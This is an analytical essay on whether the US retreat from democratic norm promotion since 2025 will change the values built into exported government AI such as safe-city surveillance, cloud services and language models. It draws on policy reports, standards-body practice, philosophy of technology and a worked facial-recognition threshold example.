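# How retreat from democratic norm promotion shapes the values built into exported AI

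## Norm promotion and the trade in government AI

Democratic norm promotion means pressing other governments on elections, the rule of law, rights and transparency through diplomacy, aid, conditions and coalitions. For about fifty years the United States did more of it than any other country, though European governments, Canada, Japan and others also did it. Since January 2025 the United States has dropped most of this work. Carothers (2026), in *America Walks Away from Global Democracy*, puts the cut in its democracy aid at close to 90 per cent. Over the same period Washington has set out to sell more artificial intelligence abroad, with an American AI Exports Program to help its companies. Many of the customers are governments, and some of what they buy affects issues that foreign diplomats used to raise with them, such as whom the police may track and what an official chatbot will say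 about the ruling party.

It is hard to tell whether the loss of that pressure changes the AI. The American shift is less than two years old and government contracts run for years, so most of the systems now in use probably predate it. It also matters whether a government retreats, by cutting or stopping the pressure, or reverses, by acting against the norms themselves, for example by campaigning for its favourite in another country's election. Carothers accuses the present administration of both. Retreat leaves sellers and buyers to their own preferences, but reversal may push them towards something worse.

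### What the pressure consisted of

Wolff and Spanger (2017), in *The interaction of interests and norms in international democracy promotion*, sort the instruments into election observation and similar monitoring, foreign aid, diplomacy, conditions, and military force. Force plays no part in the trade in AI, but the others do or could. It also helps to include coalitions of governments and diplomacy over technical standards.

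Public criticism is the easiest way to promote democratic norms. In the United States it has had a legal basis since the 1970s, when Congress restricted security aid for governments that grossly and consistently violated human rights. According to the news site NOTUS, Congress also required the State Department to report each year on the human rights record of countries receiving aid. Diplomats could distance themselves from a leader too, as the United States partly did with Turkish president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan when he consolidated power in the mid-2010s.

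The National Endowment for Democracy, a grant-making body founded in 1983, and later the aid agency USAID and the State Department funded election monitoring, stronger courts and parliaments, and watchdogs such as independent media, rights defenders and anti-corruption groups. The watchdogs are the most likely link between democracy aid and AI, since somebody has to find a surveillance contract before anyone can object to it. Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, describes a national outcry over a plan by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei for a thousand cameras in Belgrade that could recognise faces and licence plates. Local commentators feared that the authorities would use the system against dissenters. Whether foreign money sustained such critics has to be shown case by case.

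One way to promote democratic norms is to make money, trade or membership conditional on conduct. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, made good governance a condition of its funding. Youngs and Carothers (2026) report in *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support* that the European Union has started to tighten its democratic demands on Serbia and some other Balkan candidates for membership. Exports can carry similar conditions. The seller, the lender or the government that licenses the sale can set terms for how a product is used, who uses it and how it is overseen, such as requiring a judge's approval before police run a facial recognition search.

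Coalitions let governments object together. The United States helped found the Open Government Partnership in 2011, and the Biden administration began the Summits for Democracy. American diplomats also gathered votes in multilateral bodies, which smaller foreign services could seldom do as well. The results were uneven. Carothers, Kleinfeld and Youngs (2025), in *What Future for International Democracy Support?*, judge that the Summit process delivered relatively little.

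Standards diplomacy is a less familiar form of norm promotion. Governments send delegates to the organisations that write technical specifications, where they can argue for or against features that affect rights. Brookings' *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption* (2022) urged the State Department to work with technical experts and propose alternative facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

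Carothers regards the American record as a large net gain for democracy, but writes that American rhetoric almost always went further than the policy. Carothers and colleagues point out that the most intensive American efforts went to weaker countries, and that high-level support for reform was much milder where a government was willing to side with the United States. They add that autocracies hardened for two decades despite tens of billions of dollars and euros in democracy aid.

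Wolff and Spanger attribute the double standard to more than hypocrisy. Helping to remove an elected government plainly breaches democratic norms and brings uncertain rewards, so democracies hesitate to do it even when that government threatens their interests. Continuing to work with a helpful autocrat is a less obvious breach, and the benefits are immediate. This is awkward for AI because some of the keenest customers are autocratic partners of this kind. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as wealthy dictatorships that want a major role in advanced AI. Where democracies put little pressure on such partners to begin with, ending that pressure can't change much.

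### What governments buy, and from whom

Surveillance AI covers tools that identify, track or sort people. Police forces and city governments often buy it as a safe city system, a package of cameras, a command centre and analysis software. Nairobi, Kenya, has a well-known one. Huawei, quoted by Feldstein, says it installed 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic surveillance systems there and set up a national command centre to support more than 9,000 officers at 195 police stations. *Ground Control System*, a product page from the Chinese camera maker Hikvision, offers body-worn cameras and portable domes for areas that fixed cameras miss, with alarms that feed the command centre.

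Chinese banks lend African governments large sums to buy such packages from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, according to the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre. Eleven African countries have together spent at least $2 billion on them, according to an institute figure cited in IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026).

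Facial recognition, the component that worries critics most, compares a face in live or stored footage with a database of images. Much of its effect depends on details that sales brochures leave out, such as where the database came from, how long the system keeps footage, and who may run a search. A buyer who doesn't ask about them gets the default settings.

Chinese companies were the leading suppliers of surveillance AI when Feldstein surveyed the field in 2019, but IBM, Palantir and Cisco also sold it, as did NEC of Japan and firms from France, Germany and Israel. Repressive governments rarely relied on one source. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei was working on safe cities, NEC supplied facial recognition cameras, the British arms maker BAE supplied mass surveillance systems, and Google was due to provide cloud servers. Buyers sometimes made the first approach. A Thai interior ministry official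 told Feldstein that China had not offered any AI and that "Thais have to ask".

Governments also buy the computing that other AI runs on. A cloud service rents customers computing power and storage in somebody else's data centre. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead this business worldwide, while Alibaba and Huawei compete hard on price, particularly in South-East Asia. Many governments want the data centre on their own soil so that they keep control of the data, but lack the money or engineers to build one alone. The choice of supplier tends to last, because switching means new infrastructure, new software and retrained staff. A cloud provider also has leverage that a camera seller lacks, because it can limit or withdraw computing power after the sale, as the Carnegie Endowment notes.

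Language models are the newest product in this trade. They are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise, translate and draft, so ministries can use them in schools, clinics or public service desks. Some run only on the developer's servers, where the developer can enforce rules of use and change the model's behaviour. Others are open-weight models, whose trained parameters the buyer can download, run and alter. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have become known for their open-weight models. The Carnegie Endowment worries that slight design choices, in downloaded models as well as hosted ones, could tilt what people in many countries read about China and the United States.

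Much of China's side of the trade falls under the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of its Belt and Road Initiative, which covers networks, data centres, surveillance and cloud services. Chinese state banks generally lend without requiring economic or political reform, though there may be unspoken expectations about foreign policy. A borrower can reasonably see the lack of reform conditions as respect for its sovereignty. The United States has more recently responded with the full-stack package, which combines hardware, data tools, models, security and applications in a single offer.

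### What a standards body does

Buyers and sellers rely on standards bodies, which write agreed technical specifications, so that their equipment works together. *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), defines a standard as "an agreed norm defining a way of doing something in a repeatable manner". Wi-Fi and the JPEG image format are both standards.

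Standards bodies differ in who makes decisions. At the ITU, states are the core members and only they may vote, but companies and universities can join the study groups that do the drafting. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is non-governmental. It says that experts nominated by its national members draft texts in technical committees, and that the work proceeds by consensus and voting. Like ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which handles electrical and electronic technology, has one member body per country. Anyone can take part in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's core protocols.

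Compliance with technical standards is usually voluntary. The ITU has more than 6,000 Recommendations in force and describes them as non-mandatory until a country adopts them in law. Firms still have reason to comply, because a firm that ignores a common standard may be shut out of the market, and some governments write standards into their regulations. A country with few engineers may well adopt an international standard unchanged.

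OHCHR argues that standards reflect the interests and values of the people who help write them. It gives the example of HTTP, the protocol behind web pages, whose lack of built-in encryption helped mass surveillance programmes to emerge. A face recognition standard could have similar effects. If it listed ethnicity among the details a camera system should record, manufacturers everywhere would have a reason to add that function, including those whose first customers had no use for it.

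### The argument

The case for thinking that the retreat will change exported AI has four premises.

1. Leading democracies pressed democratic norms on other governments and have stopped.

2. Exported AI carries values.

3. The pressure helped to decide which values.

4. What now fills the gap carries different ones.

Conclusion: exported AI will favour state control more than it otherwise would.

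Premise 1 makes one claim about the past and one about the present, and each needs its own check. First, past pressure must have reached the governments that buy AI, which is doubtful for rich and friendly autocracies. Second, the pressure must have stopped beyond Washington too, or Washington's retreat must at least be too large for others to make up. Evidence that European and other democracies still press these governments about as hard as before, or that nobody ever pressed them much, would count against the premise.

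Premise 2 concerns built-in values, meaning the choices about people's rights and the state's power that a system's functions, default settings, trained behaviour and rules of use make more likely. Feldstein, however, calls AI surveillance technology "value neutral" and argues that whether a state abuses it depends mainly on the quality of the country's governance. The premise would be hard to defend if similar governments ended up with the same practices whichever supplier's system they installed.

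The argument depends most on premise 3. Pressure might have influenced buyers, who feared public criticism, the loss of aid or a well-funded local watchdog. It might have influenced sellers through export licences or concern for their reputation, or shaped the specifications that delegates negotiated in committee. Each of these effects is plausible, but none follows from the existence of pressure alone, since a diplomat can complain about a rigged election for years without mentioning a camera contract. The premise would fail if governments under heavy pressure bought the same functions on the same terms as governments under none.

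Premise 4 supports the conclusion only if "different" means more favourable to state control. Chinese suppliers and lenders are the usual candidates to fill the gap, and the title of Brookings' *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* reflects fear of that outcome. American companies selling without the old conditions, European rules, or the buyer's own wishes could also fill it. Evidence that the new systems come with much the same functions, defaults and terms as those they displace would count against the premise.

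The conclusion is that exported AI will favour the state more than it would have if American pressure had continued, not that it will be repressive. Nobody can observe that alternative, and the forecast could come true for reasons unrelated to the retreat. For example, if police forces buy more intrusive systems because prices have fallen and a bank has offered a loan, state control increases, but American diplomacy may have played no part.

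## What has been withdrawn since 2025

Premise 1, that the pressure stops, only loosely describes what the United States has done since January 2025. A government can stop criticising others, withdraw the means of pressure (chiefly money, staff and membership of coalitions), or act against the norm it used to defend. Critics often treat these as the same thing, but each would affect a buyer of surveillance AI differently. If the American embassy keeps quiet about a new camera network, a local watchdog may still object. If the watchdog has also lost its grant, perhaps nobody will. If American agencies adopt the same tools, the buyer can cite them as a precedent.

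Carothers has compiled the fullest record of the change. He lists eight policies that the Trump administration has cut back or reversed, and three newer practices that actively help autocrats. He deplores all of it, and some of his claims about motive are debatable, but the administration's own documents confirm many of the facts.

### Silence

On 17 July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told all American embassies and consulates to comment publicly on a foreign election only where the United States has a "clear and compelling" foreign policy interest in doing so. Their messages should be short, congratulate the winner and avoid any view on whether the vote was fair or the country democratic, according to the cable quoted in *Trump administration tells embassies to rein in criticism of foreign elections* (Associated Press, 2025). They need permission from senior officials in Washington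 to denounce irregularities or even repeat what outside observers found.

American criticism had often relied on observers such as the Carter Center and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe. They can still publish their findings, but foreign governments no longer have to expect American diplomats to repeat them. Carothers gives two examples of the administration's new approach. It did not object when Turkey detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, President Erdoğan's main rival. When El Salvador's legislature changed the constitution to let President Nayib Bukele rule indefinitely, Washington's response was neutral or, on some readings, favourable. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Diplomacy Without Consequences*, thinks it quite possible that Rubio's instruction will come to be seen as the administration's most significant act in Africa.

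The cable dealt with elections and does not stop an embassy from questioning a facial recognition contract. But it also instructed posts to avoid statements that invoke any particular ideology, and a cautious diplomat could take that to cover surveillance too. How many have read it that way is unknown. A later secretary of state could cancel the cable quickly but could not reverse the cuts to aid as quickly.

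### Money and staff

The administration cut American democracy aid by close to 90 per cent in less than six months. Carothers argues that the cut was deliberate rather than a side effect of closing USAID, and that officials saw the aid as a cover for "woke" values and as hostile to friendly right-leaning governments. The National Endowment for Democracy survives because Congress keeps funding it, despite the administration's repeated attempts to eliminate its budget. That budget is only about a tenth of what the United States used to spend on democracy aid.

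The administration has closed or shrunk the offices that argued for democracy inside the government. It abolished the democracy and human rights directorate at the National Security Council and disbanded the equivalent bureau at USAID. At the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor, it let go a significant share of the staff and, according to Carothers, turned the rest towards causes such as supporting the political right in Europe. A future president who wanted to restart the work would first have to hire new staff.

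Some of the lost funding had paid for privacy tools that the State Department bureau supported around the world, including in Iran (Linzer and Bhatia, 2026, *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation*). These included virtual private networks, which help people get around censorship by disguising their internet traffic.

In Serbia, where local critics fought Huawei's cameras, President Aleksandar Vučić stepped up his campaign against independent outlets after Washington halted its aid to foreign media in 2025. Carothers quotes Reporters Without Borders, which described police raids and accusations of foreign influence tied to USAID. He concedes that it is hard to trace such acts directly to Washington, and he doesn't connect the raids with surveillance. Still, a camera contract more easily goes unnoticed in a country with fewer working journalists.

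### Leaving the coalitions

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to leave 66 international bodies as soon as possible. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. For UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

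Several bodies on the list matter to democracy, including the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance; the UN Democracy Fund, which the United States founded with India in 2005; and the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe advisory body that has called for stricter rules on spyware. The ITU, where governments negotiate telecommunications standards, is not on the list, though the president's review of other memberships continues.

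The administration gave no separate reason for each exit, so any explanation of why it left a particular body is partly guesswork. In *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*, published by Just Security, a former president of one of the abandoned organisations suspects that the exits reflect a general distaste for human rights bodies, gender programmes and work against disinformation, and a wish to keep AI development free of human rights safeguards. He also notes that the United States left only three cyber-related organisations out of the many it belongs to.

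One of those three, the Freedom Online Coalition, bears more directly on exported AI than anything else on the list. It began in 2011 at a conference in The Hague, where Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, argued that the rights people have offline should also apply online. It started with about 15 governments and had 42 when the United States left. Its members consult each other, issue joint statements by consensus and coordinate diplomatic pressure, but the coalition makes no treaties and can't punish anyone. In 2022 the United States led a statement, backed by every member, that condemned Iran for shutting down the internet during mass protests. According to Komaitis (2026), in *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom*, the coalition also pressed technology companies to give the protesters ways around the blackout.

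The coalition also worked on international law. Russia had proposed a UN treaty on cybercrime, and rights groups feared that governments would use it against dissent. Coalition members publicly committed to defending human rights in the negotiations, and the coalition's advisory network gave the groups access to delegates. The treaty adopted in December 2024 still disappointed the groups. Linzer and Bhatia, who work for one of them, think Russia would have got much more of what it wanted without the coalition's work, which is plausible but cannot be tested.

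### The surveillance principles

The United States chaired the Freedom Online Coalition in 2023, and its priorities included human-rights-based safeguards for AI. That March the coalition, which then had 36 members, agreed on the *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023), which apply directly to safe city systems. The principles address internet controls that suppress rights, data analysis that singles out critics or minorities, and video surveillance paired with AI to identify and track people without a proper legal basis.

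Much of the advice concerns details that a camera supplier would otherwise settle by default. Governments should collect only the information they need and keep it only as long as they need it, perhaps with timed deletion. They should use facial recognition and other biometric tools only when lawful and appropriate. The members also encouraged governments to log how officials use the systems so that somebody can check later, and asked for open procurement policies and regular tests for discriminatory effects.

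The State Department announced that the United States and 44 other participants in the Summit for Democracy had endorsed the principles. In October 2023 the American ambassador, Michèle Taylor, spoke for 59 countries on the need for safeguards in the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement Presented at the 54th Session of the UN Human Rights Council* (2023).

The principles were weak from the start. They are voluntary, so a regime that wanted cameras for repression had no reason to sign, and members may apply them differently according to their own laws. A buyer is supposed to require its vendors to have policies consistent with the buyer's domestic and international obligations, but this restrains very little where domestic law allows mass tracking and the government ignores its international obligations. The principles mostly cover governments as users of surveillance technology and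 offer far less guidance to governments whose companies sell it.

The United States sent its formal letter of withdrawal from the coalition to Switzerland, the current chair, on 10 February 2026, according to the Freedom Online Coalition (2026). The remaining members can still cite the principles, which never had legal force, but the government that brought the principles to the Human Rights Council has left. Komaitis expects the coalition to survive, and perhaps to benefit from being less exposed to swings in American politics, but he expects its statements to have less reach without a member that could draw on trade, security and aid at once. The account in Just Security is more pessimistic about the coalition's future. Neither author gives a case in which the principles changed what a government bought, so the loss to diplomacy is easier to establish than any loss to people under surveillance.

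The United States withdrew from the Open Government Partnership by a separate letter on 15 January 2026. Governments of the partnership's more than 70 member countries draw up commitments on issues such as access to information, public procurement and corruption. Its link to AI is looser, but open procurement is how outsiders learn what a police force has ordered. In February, after the United States, its best-known founder, had left, the partnership published a reform agenda for accountable AI in government.

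### Spyware

Spyware, which secretly takes over a phone, need not involve AI, but it is relevant here because American policy towards its sellers went well beyond voluntary principles. In late 2021 the Commerce Department added NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, to a trade blacklist, the Entity List. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned people connected with a rival product, Predator.

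A 2023 executive order bars federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that poses significant security risks or, as quoted by the digital rights group Access Now, "significant risks of improper use by a foreign government", including use that enables human rights abuses. A company whose foreign customers spied on journalists could therefore lose its federal contracts. The ban was never complete, because the order does not cover spyware that the government makes itself and does not mention purchases by state and local authorities, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *Spy Games*.

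The present administration has loosened this policy but not scrapped it, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). In August 2025 it revived a $2 million contract between Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Paragon Solutions, which the Biden administration had frozen for review in 2024. Independent researchers had confirmed that Paragon's phone-hacking tool, Graphite, was used against journalists and activists in Italy. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three senior figures linked to the spyware Predator. Two months later, a Greek court convicted one of them over abuses of the tool.

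ICE closed out the Paragon contract in January 2026. But in April its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved a spyware tool, which he didn't name, and had certified that its use complied with the 2023 order. When NPR (2026) asked whether agents still had Paragon's products, the Department of Homeland Security would neither confirm nor deny it.

The known facts are not enough to support Carothers's view that American agencies are imitating autocracies such as China in their use of digital surveillance. Police in a democracy can hack a suspect's phone under a warrant, and outsiders have been unable to learn whether ICE's agents obtain warrants. Lifting the Predator sanctions is stronger evidence that the United States has changed sides, because it removed a penalty for selling tools that governments had abused.

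### Acting against the norm

The clearest reversals concern elections. Trump has endorsed candidates in Honduras, Japan, Hungary and Colombia, and Vice President JD Vance travelled to Budapest to urge Hungarians to vote for Viktor Orbán, who lost. Shortly before Argentina's legislative elections in October 2025, Trump made a $20 billion currency swap conditional on a result that favoured President Javier Milei. When Brazil prosecuted its former president Jair Bolsonaro for plotting a coup, the administration imposed high tariffs in response. Earlier US administrations also interfered in elections, often covertly during the Cold War, and the George W. Bush administration used aid to help the Fatah party against Hamas in 2006. Carothers objects that the current administration interferes far more often and does so openly.

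The change on digital rights is less clear. The administration attacks the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and in December 2025 it revoked the American visas of several prominent Europeans because of their work on platform rules. Carothers and the affected Europeans see this as pressure on democracies, while the administration sees it as defending free speech, but neither view has much bearing on police cameras.

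### The administration's case

The administration does not accept that it has turned against democracy. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) commits it to stop "hectoring" the Gulf monarchies about their traditions and forms of government, and to applaud reform that comes from within. In Africa, it wants trade and investment to replace the spread of "liberal ideology". Its general rule is to seek good relations with other countries "without imposing on them democratic or other social change", which the White House says is not hypocritical. The position has some force, because two decades of democracy aid did not stop autocracies from hardening, and governments that resent lectures can buy elsewhere.

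Another argument for withdrawal is sovereignty. In *Withdrawal from Wasteful, Ineffective, or Harmful International Organizations*, Rubio (2026) described a "sprawling architecture of global governance" as dominated by progressive ideology, and he closed USAID on similar grounds. In a longer memo, which Fox News quoted in *State Department declares international bureaucracies no longer get blank checks from US*, he complained of hundreds of opaque bodies with overlapping mandates.

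Edward Forst, head of the General Services Administration, explained the US withdrawal from the Open Government Partnership in *US Letter of Withdrawal Open Government Partnership* (2026). He objected that no outside body may judge an elected American government, that the partnership had taken up causes such as feminism and "anti-police bias", and that many members only pretended to reform. He also objected to the cost, which he put at more than $5.6 million to date.

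Aidan Eyakuze, chief executive of the Open Government Partnership, replied in its *GSA Response Letter* (2026) that governments write their own commitments and that the organisation has no authority over national policy. He seems right about that. The money is also trivial, at roughly $400,000 a year since 2011. Forst's complaint about sham reformers is harder to dismiss, because membership can make a government that changes little look better. The partnership does sometimes act on this problem, and in April 2026 it permanently suspended Georgia.

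Free speech is the one democratic norm that the administration still presses, mainly on its allies. The White House promises to oppose "elite-driven, anti-democratic restrictions on core liberties" in Europe and the English-speaking world, and wants to cultivate resistance to Europe's current course inside European countries. It justifies treating allies differently by saying that countries which claim to share American principles should live up to them. This reasoning is coherent, but it means that Washington puts the least pressure on the governments most likely to turn AI on their opponents. The policy also conflicts with the administration's promise to respect sovereignty, as did Trump's backing of one side in the 2025 elections in Honduras and Argentina.

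American diplomats have meanwhile taken on the job of promoting American technology. The White House considers it a core interest that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, "drive the world forward". In the Western Hemisphere, it instructs embassies to track major government contracts and American officials to help American companies win them. A diplomat who might once have asked how the police would use a system may now be trying to sell it, although the export licences and sales programme behind this effort come with their own terms.

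### Selective pressure and what survives

The retreat will affect some countries more than others because Washington never pressed them all equally. The United States usually treated friendly autocrats mildly, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's complaint about hectoring the Gulf. For Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the retreat has probably ended little more than occasional criticism. It should matter more in poorer countries where American grants kept newspapers and rights groups going.

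The United States was also selective in promoting democratic norms on digital surveillance before 2025. The FBI tested Pegasus spyware in 2020 and 2021, the Drug Enforcement Administration was using Graphite by 2022, and ICE signed its contract with Paragon, which makes Graphite, while Joe Biden was president. Foreign governments could already have cited these examples when American officials criticized their surveillance.

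Several earlier measures remain in place. NSO Group is still on the Entity List, although it has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying since 2020 and its chairman, David Friedman, was once Trump's bankruptcy lawyer. The 2023 spyware order still stands, and ICE still feels obliged to say that it complies. In April 2025, under the present administration, the United States was among 25 states that supported a code of practice on commercial hacking tools from the Pall Mall Process (2025), an international initiative on the trade in such tools. The code is voluntary, but its supporters commit to considering the risk of internal repression when they license exports.

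The administration could also point to the removal of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and its pressure on Cuba as support for democracy, though Carothers doubts that it wants a democratic transition in either country. Other democracies still fund some of the older kind of democracy support, but he thinks their funding cannot make up for the withdrawn American money. The Freedom Online Coalition has said it remains open to working with the United States again.

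## What it means for an AI system to have values built in

The loss of American pressure can change the values in exported AI only if exported AI has values. Premise 2 is that it does, whereas Feldstein views surveillance technology as neutral. Philosophers of technology were debating this question long before police forces bought facial recognition, and some of their tests work quite well on a safe city contract.

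### Low bridges and the reply that only use matters

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that machines and structures can have political qualities, and that people should judge them for those as well as for their efficiency. His famous example is a set of about two hundred low overpasses above the parkways of Long Island, near New York. On Winner's account, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. Winner also thought that some technologies require a particular political arrangement, or at least fit one unusually well. His clearest example was the atom bomb, which is so lethal that it needs a centralised, strictly hierarchical chain of command. Surveillance AI might fit centralised policing unusually well, but it doesn't require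 an authoritarian state, since many democracies use it.

The history behind the bridges is doubtful. The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that American parkways excluded buses and lorries anyway, so Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to. People could also reach the beaches by other roads. The evidence for his motive rests on two interviews that his biographer conducted decades later.

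If Joerges is right, a traffic rule kept the buses out and the height of the bridges made little difference. Anyone who studies a camera system without the police regulations around it could repeat Winner's mistake and blame the product for what a law did. But an object can also preserve a policy after the people who wanted it have gone. If New York had repealed the rule, buses would still not have fitted under the bridges, and raising two hundred of them would have cost a great deal.

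The philosopher Joseph Pitt denies that objects contain values at all. He writes that in a blueprint of one of the overpasses he would find numbers for its height and the depth of the roadbed, but no value. He thinks values are endorsements that move people to act, so they belong to people. He also thinks that talk of values in machines helps people escape blame, since someone always chose to use the machine. By his argument, a camera network's retention period of 365 days would be a number in a settings file, and the police chief who leaves it there would be responsible for the result.

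In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller argues that a value can be any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, whether or not it moves anyone to act, and that an object can favour one state of affairs over another. On his test, an object embodies a value if one of its functions serves that value and the physical features it needs to perform that function well have no other reasonable justification. The bars that divide city benches into single seats pass, because their purpose is to stop homeless people from lying down. A camera function that labels passers-by by ethnicity would probably pass too. A sharper lens would not, because it has many innocent uses. The test is deliberately narrow and would miss many of the choices that worry critics of surveillance exports. A city can defend a long data retention period, for example, by pointing to slow investigations.

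Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Heyndels, for example, accepts that technology can be value-laden but thinks that recent attacks on neutrality, Miller's included, fail. Premise 2 does not depend on the outcome. Pitt grants that people's value judgments go into whatever they design, though he considers this trivial because it is true of every human decision. For exports it isn't trivial if a supplier's decision still affects police work years later, in a country that might have decided differently. Miller's best point is about how long technology can stay in use. He notes that in 2016, computers from the 1970s that read eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal. Replacing old systems means recovering knowledge that left with the people who built them.

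### Intended, embodied and realised values

In 2020 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguished between intended, embodied and realised values. Intended values are the ones designers aim at. A system embodies a value if its designers built it to serve that value and it does so when people use it properly. Realised values are the ones that come about in practice. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that. The makers of a badly designed pacemaker intended it to help the patient, but it does not embody that value because it fails to help even when used properly.

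Suppose a camera supplier adds a feature to blur bystanders' faces. If the blur fails at night, the system doesn't embody the privacy the supplier intended, at least after dark. If the blur works but the police never turn it on, the system embodies privacy but doesn't provide it to bystanders.

Van de Poel also counts people and rules as parts of an AI system, so the law on who may run a search belongs to the system as much as the camera does. This helps explain how two cities with the same equipment can treat their residents very differently. It complicates premise 2, however, because an exporter usually ships only part of the system. The premise has to be about the exported part, including any training or terms that come with it.

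Van de Poel's insistence on intention is harder to accept for this purpose. If a supplier keeps images for a year by default merely because storage is cheap, he would say that the product fails to embody privacy, not that it embodies surveillance, but residents would notice no difference. He has a good reason for the condition, because without it every possible misuse of a product would count as one of its values. A reasonable compromise is to judge a system by what happens when a buyer installs it as delivered and follows the manual. If that makes it easier for the state to track people, the supplier has built in a preference for tracking, whatever its engineers intended.

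### Where values can sit in an exported system

How firmly a supplier has built in a value depends largely on what it would cost somebody to remove it.

The hardest thing to remove from an AI system is often a function, meaning something the system can do. The seller decides at the design stage whether police software can search by face, and without that function the police can't use it to pick one protester out of a crowd. A buyer can later add a missing function by paying for another module or another supplier's software, so the lack of face search protects people only until the police can afford to add it. To remove a function, the buyer needs a version without it from the seller, or must leave it unused and hope that later police chiefs do the same. *Surveillance Technology & the Global Decline in Democracy*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), warns that companies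 could export adapted versions of the ethnicity-specific algorithms used in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has tracked Uyghurs.

Default settings are much easier to change. An administrator can adjust a retention period in a few minutes if the supplier has made the setting accessible and someone knows it exists. Shortening the period is free, but lengthening it requires buying storage. Defaults therefore matter most for buyers who never think about them, a group that probably includes small police forces without their own engineers.

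An AI system's settings do not let a buyer change what it learned in training. A face recognition model learns from example images which faces to treat as alike, and it may learn this less well for some groups than others. The buyer can usually adjust how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match, but only someone with the model and suitable data can retrain it. Other buyers must wait for the supplier to do so or replace the model. Language models that refuse certain requests pose the same problem, although buyers can retrain those with open weights.

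Testing a face recognition algorithm can be slow, as British police have found. All forces can search a suspect's picture against more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The Home Office helped commission an independent evaluation of it in winter 2023, according to the department's *Summary* of the tests, and the results came out in December 2025. When the right person is in the database, the algorithm finds them in more than 99 per cent of searches at the setting police use, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. But it wrongly matched women and Black and Asian people significantly more often than white men. The Home Office intends to use a different algorithm, from Idemia, in a new national service, and that one needed its own tests, which the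 Home Office describes in a separate *Summary* (2025). Many governments that import face recognition lack a national measurement laboratory like Britain's to do this work.

Access rules determine who may run a search, and logs determine whether anyone can find out afterwards. The buyer's administrators normally control both and can easily weaken them. A supplier can make that harder by using logs that can't be edited or by sending copies to an outside body. FAS suggests going further and exploring software that continuously shows how surveillance tools are being used and locks them if someone misuses them. Such software might one day become a standard for exports. A buyer could fairly object that it gives a foreign company, and perhaps its government, a view of domestic police work.

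Records also have to reach somebody independent. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, was in regular contact with the Home Office and police but learned of the bias in the police algorithm only about a week before it commented publicly, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The contract and the law can change without anyone touching the software. Buyer and seller can renegotiate a contract, but a seller that objects to how the police use its product has leverage only while the police still need updates, repairs or computing power from it. Legislators can rewrite the law at any time, though they may be slow. Police in Britain began public trials of live facial recognition in 2016, and ten forces now own it, according to *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), a submission from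 Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that wants tighter limits. The government was still consulting on a legal framework this year. Its proposals, as summarised in techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, include a single regulator with powers to investigate misuse. FAS counts 15 American cities with ordinances that require officials to tell the public how a surveillance tool will be used before they buy it. A government that faces no real opposition can loosen its laws just as easily.

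### An illustrative city

The numbers in this example are illustrative and describe no real place. A city's cameras scan 1,000,000 faces a day, and software compares each face with a police watchlist. It gives every comparison a similarity score and raises an alert when the score passes a set level, the match threshold. Since almost nobody who walks past is on the list, the number of wrong alerts is roughly the number of scans multiplied by the false-alert rate:

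- at 0.1 per cent, 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 wrong alerts a day;
- at 0.01 per cent, 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 wrong alerts a day.

The police can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for. Suppose 20 people on the list pass a camera each day, and the looser setting catches 18 of them while the stricter one catches 14. With the looser setting, 18 of 1,018 alerts are correct, or less than 2 per cent. With the stricter one, 14 of 114 are correct, or about 12 per cent. The stricter setting spares 900 people a day the risk of a mistaken police stop but misses four more people on the list. Which setting is better depends on how bad the city thinks it is to stop an innocent person, and on whether the list contains armed robbers or people who went to a rally, so engineers can't decide it from the data alone.

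The threshold also affects whether anyone checks the alerts properly. If a check takes ten minutes, 1,000 wrong alerts a day take about 167 hours of staff time, and 100 take about 17. Staff in a busy control room on the looser setting would be tempted to send officers out without checking.

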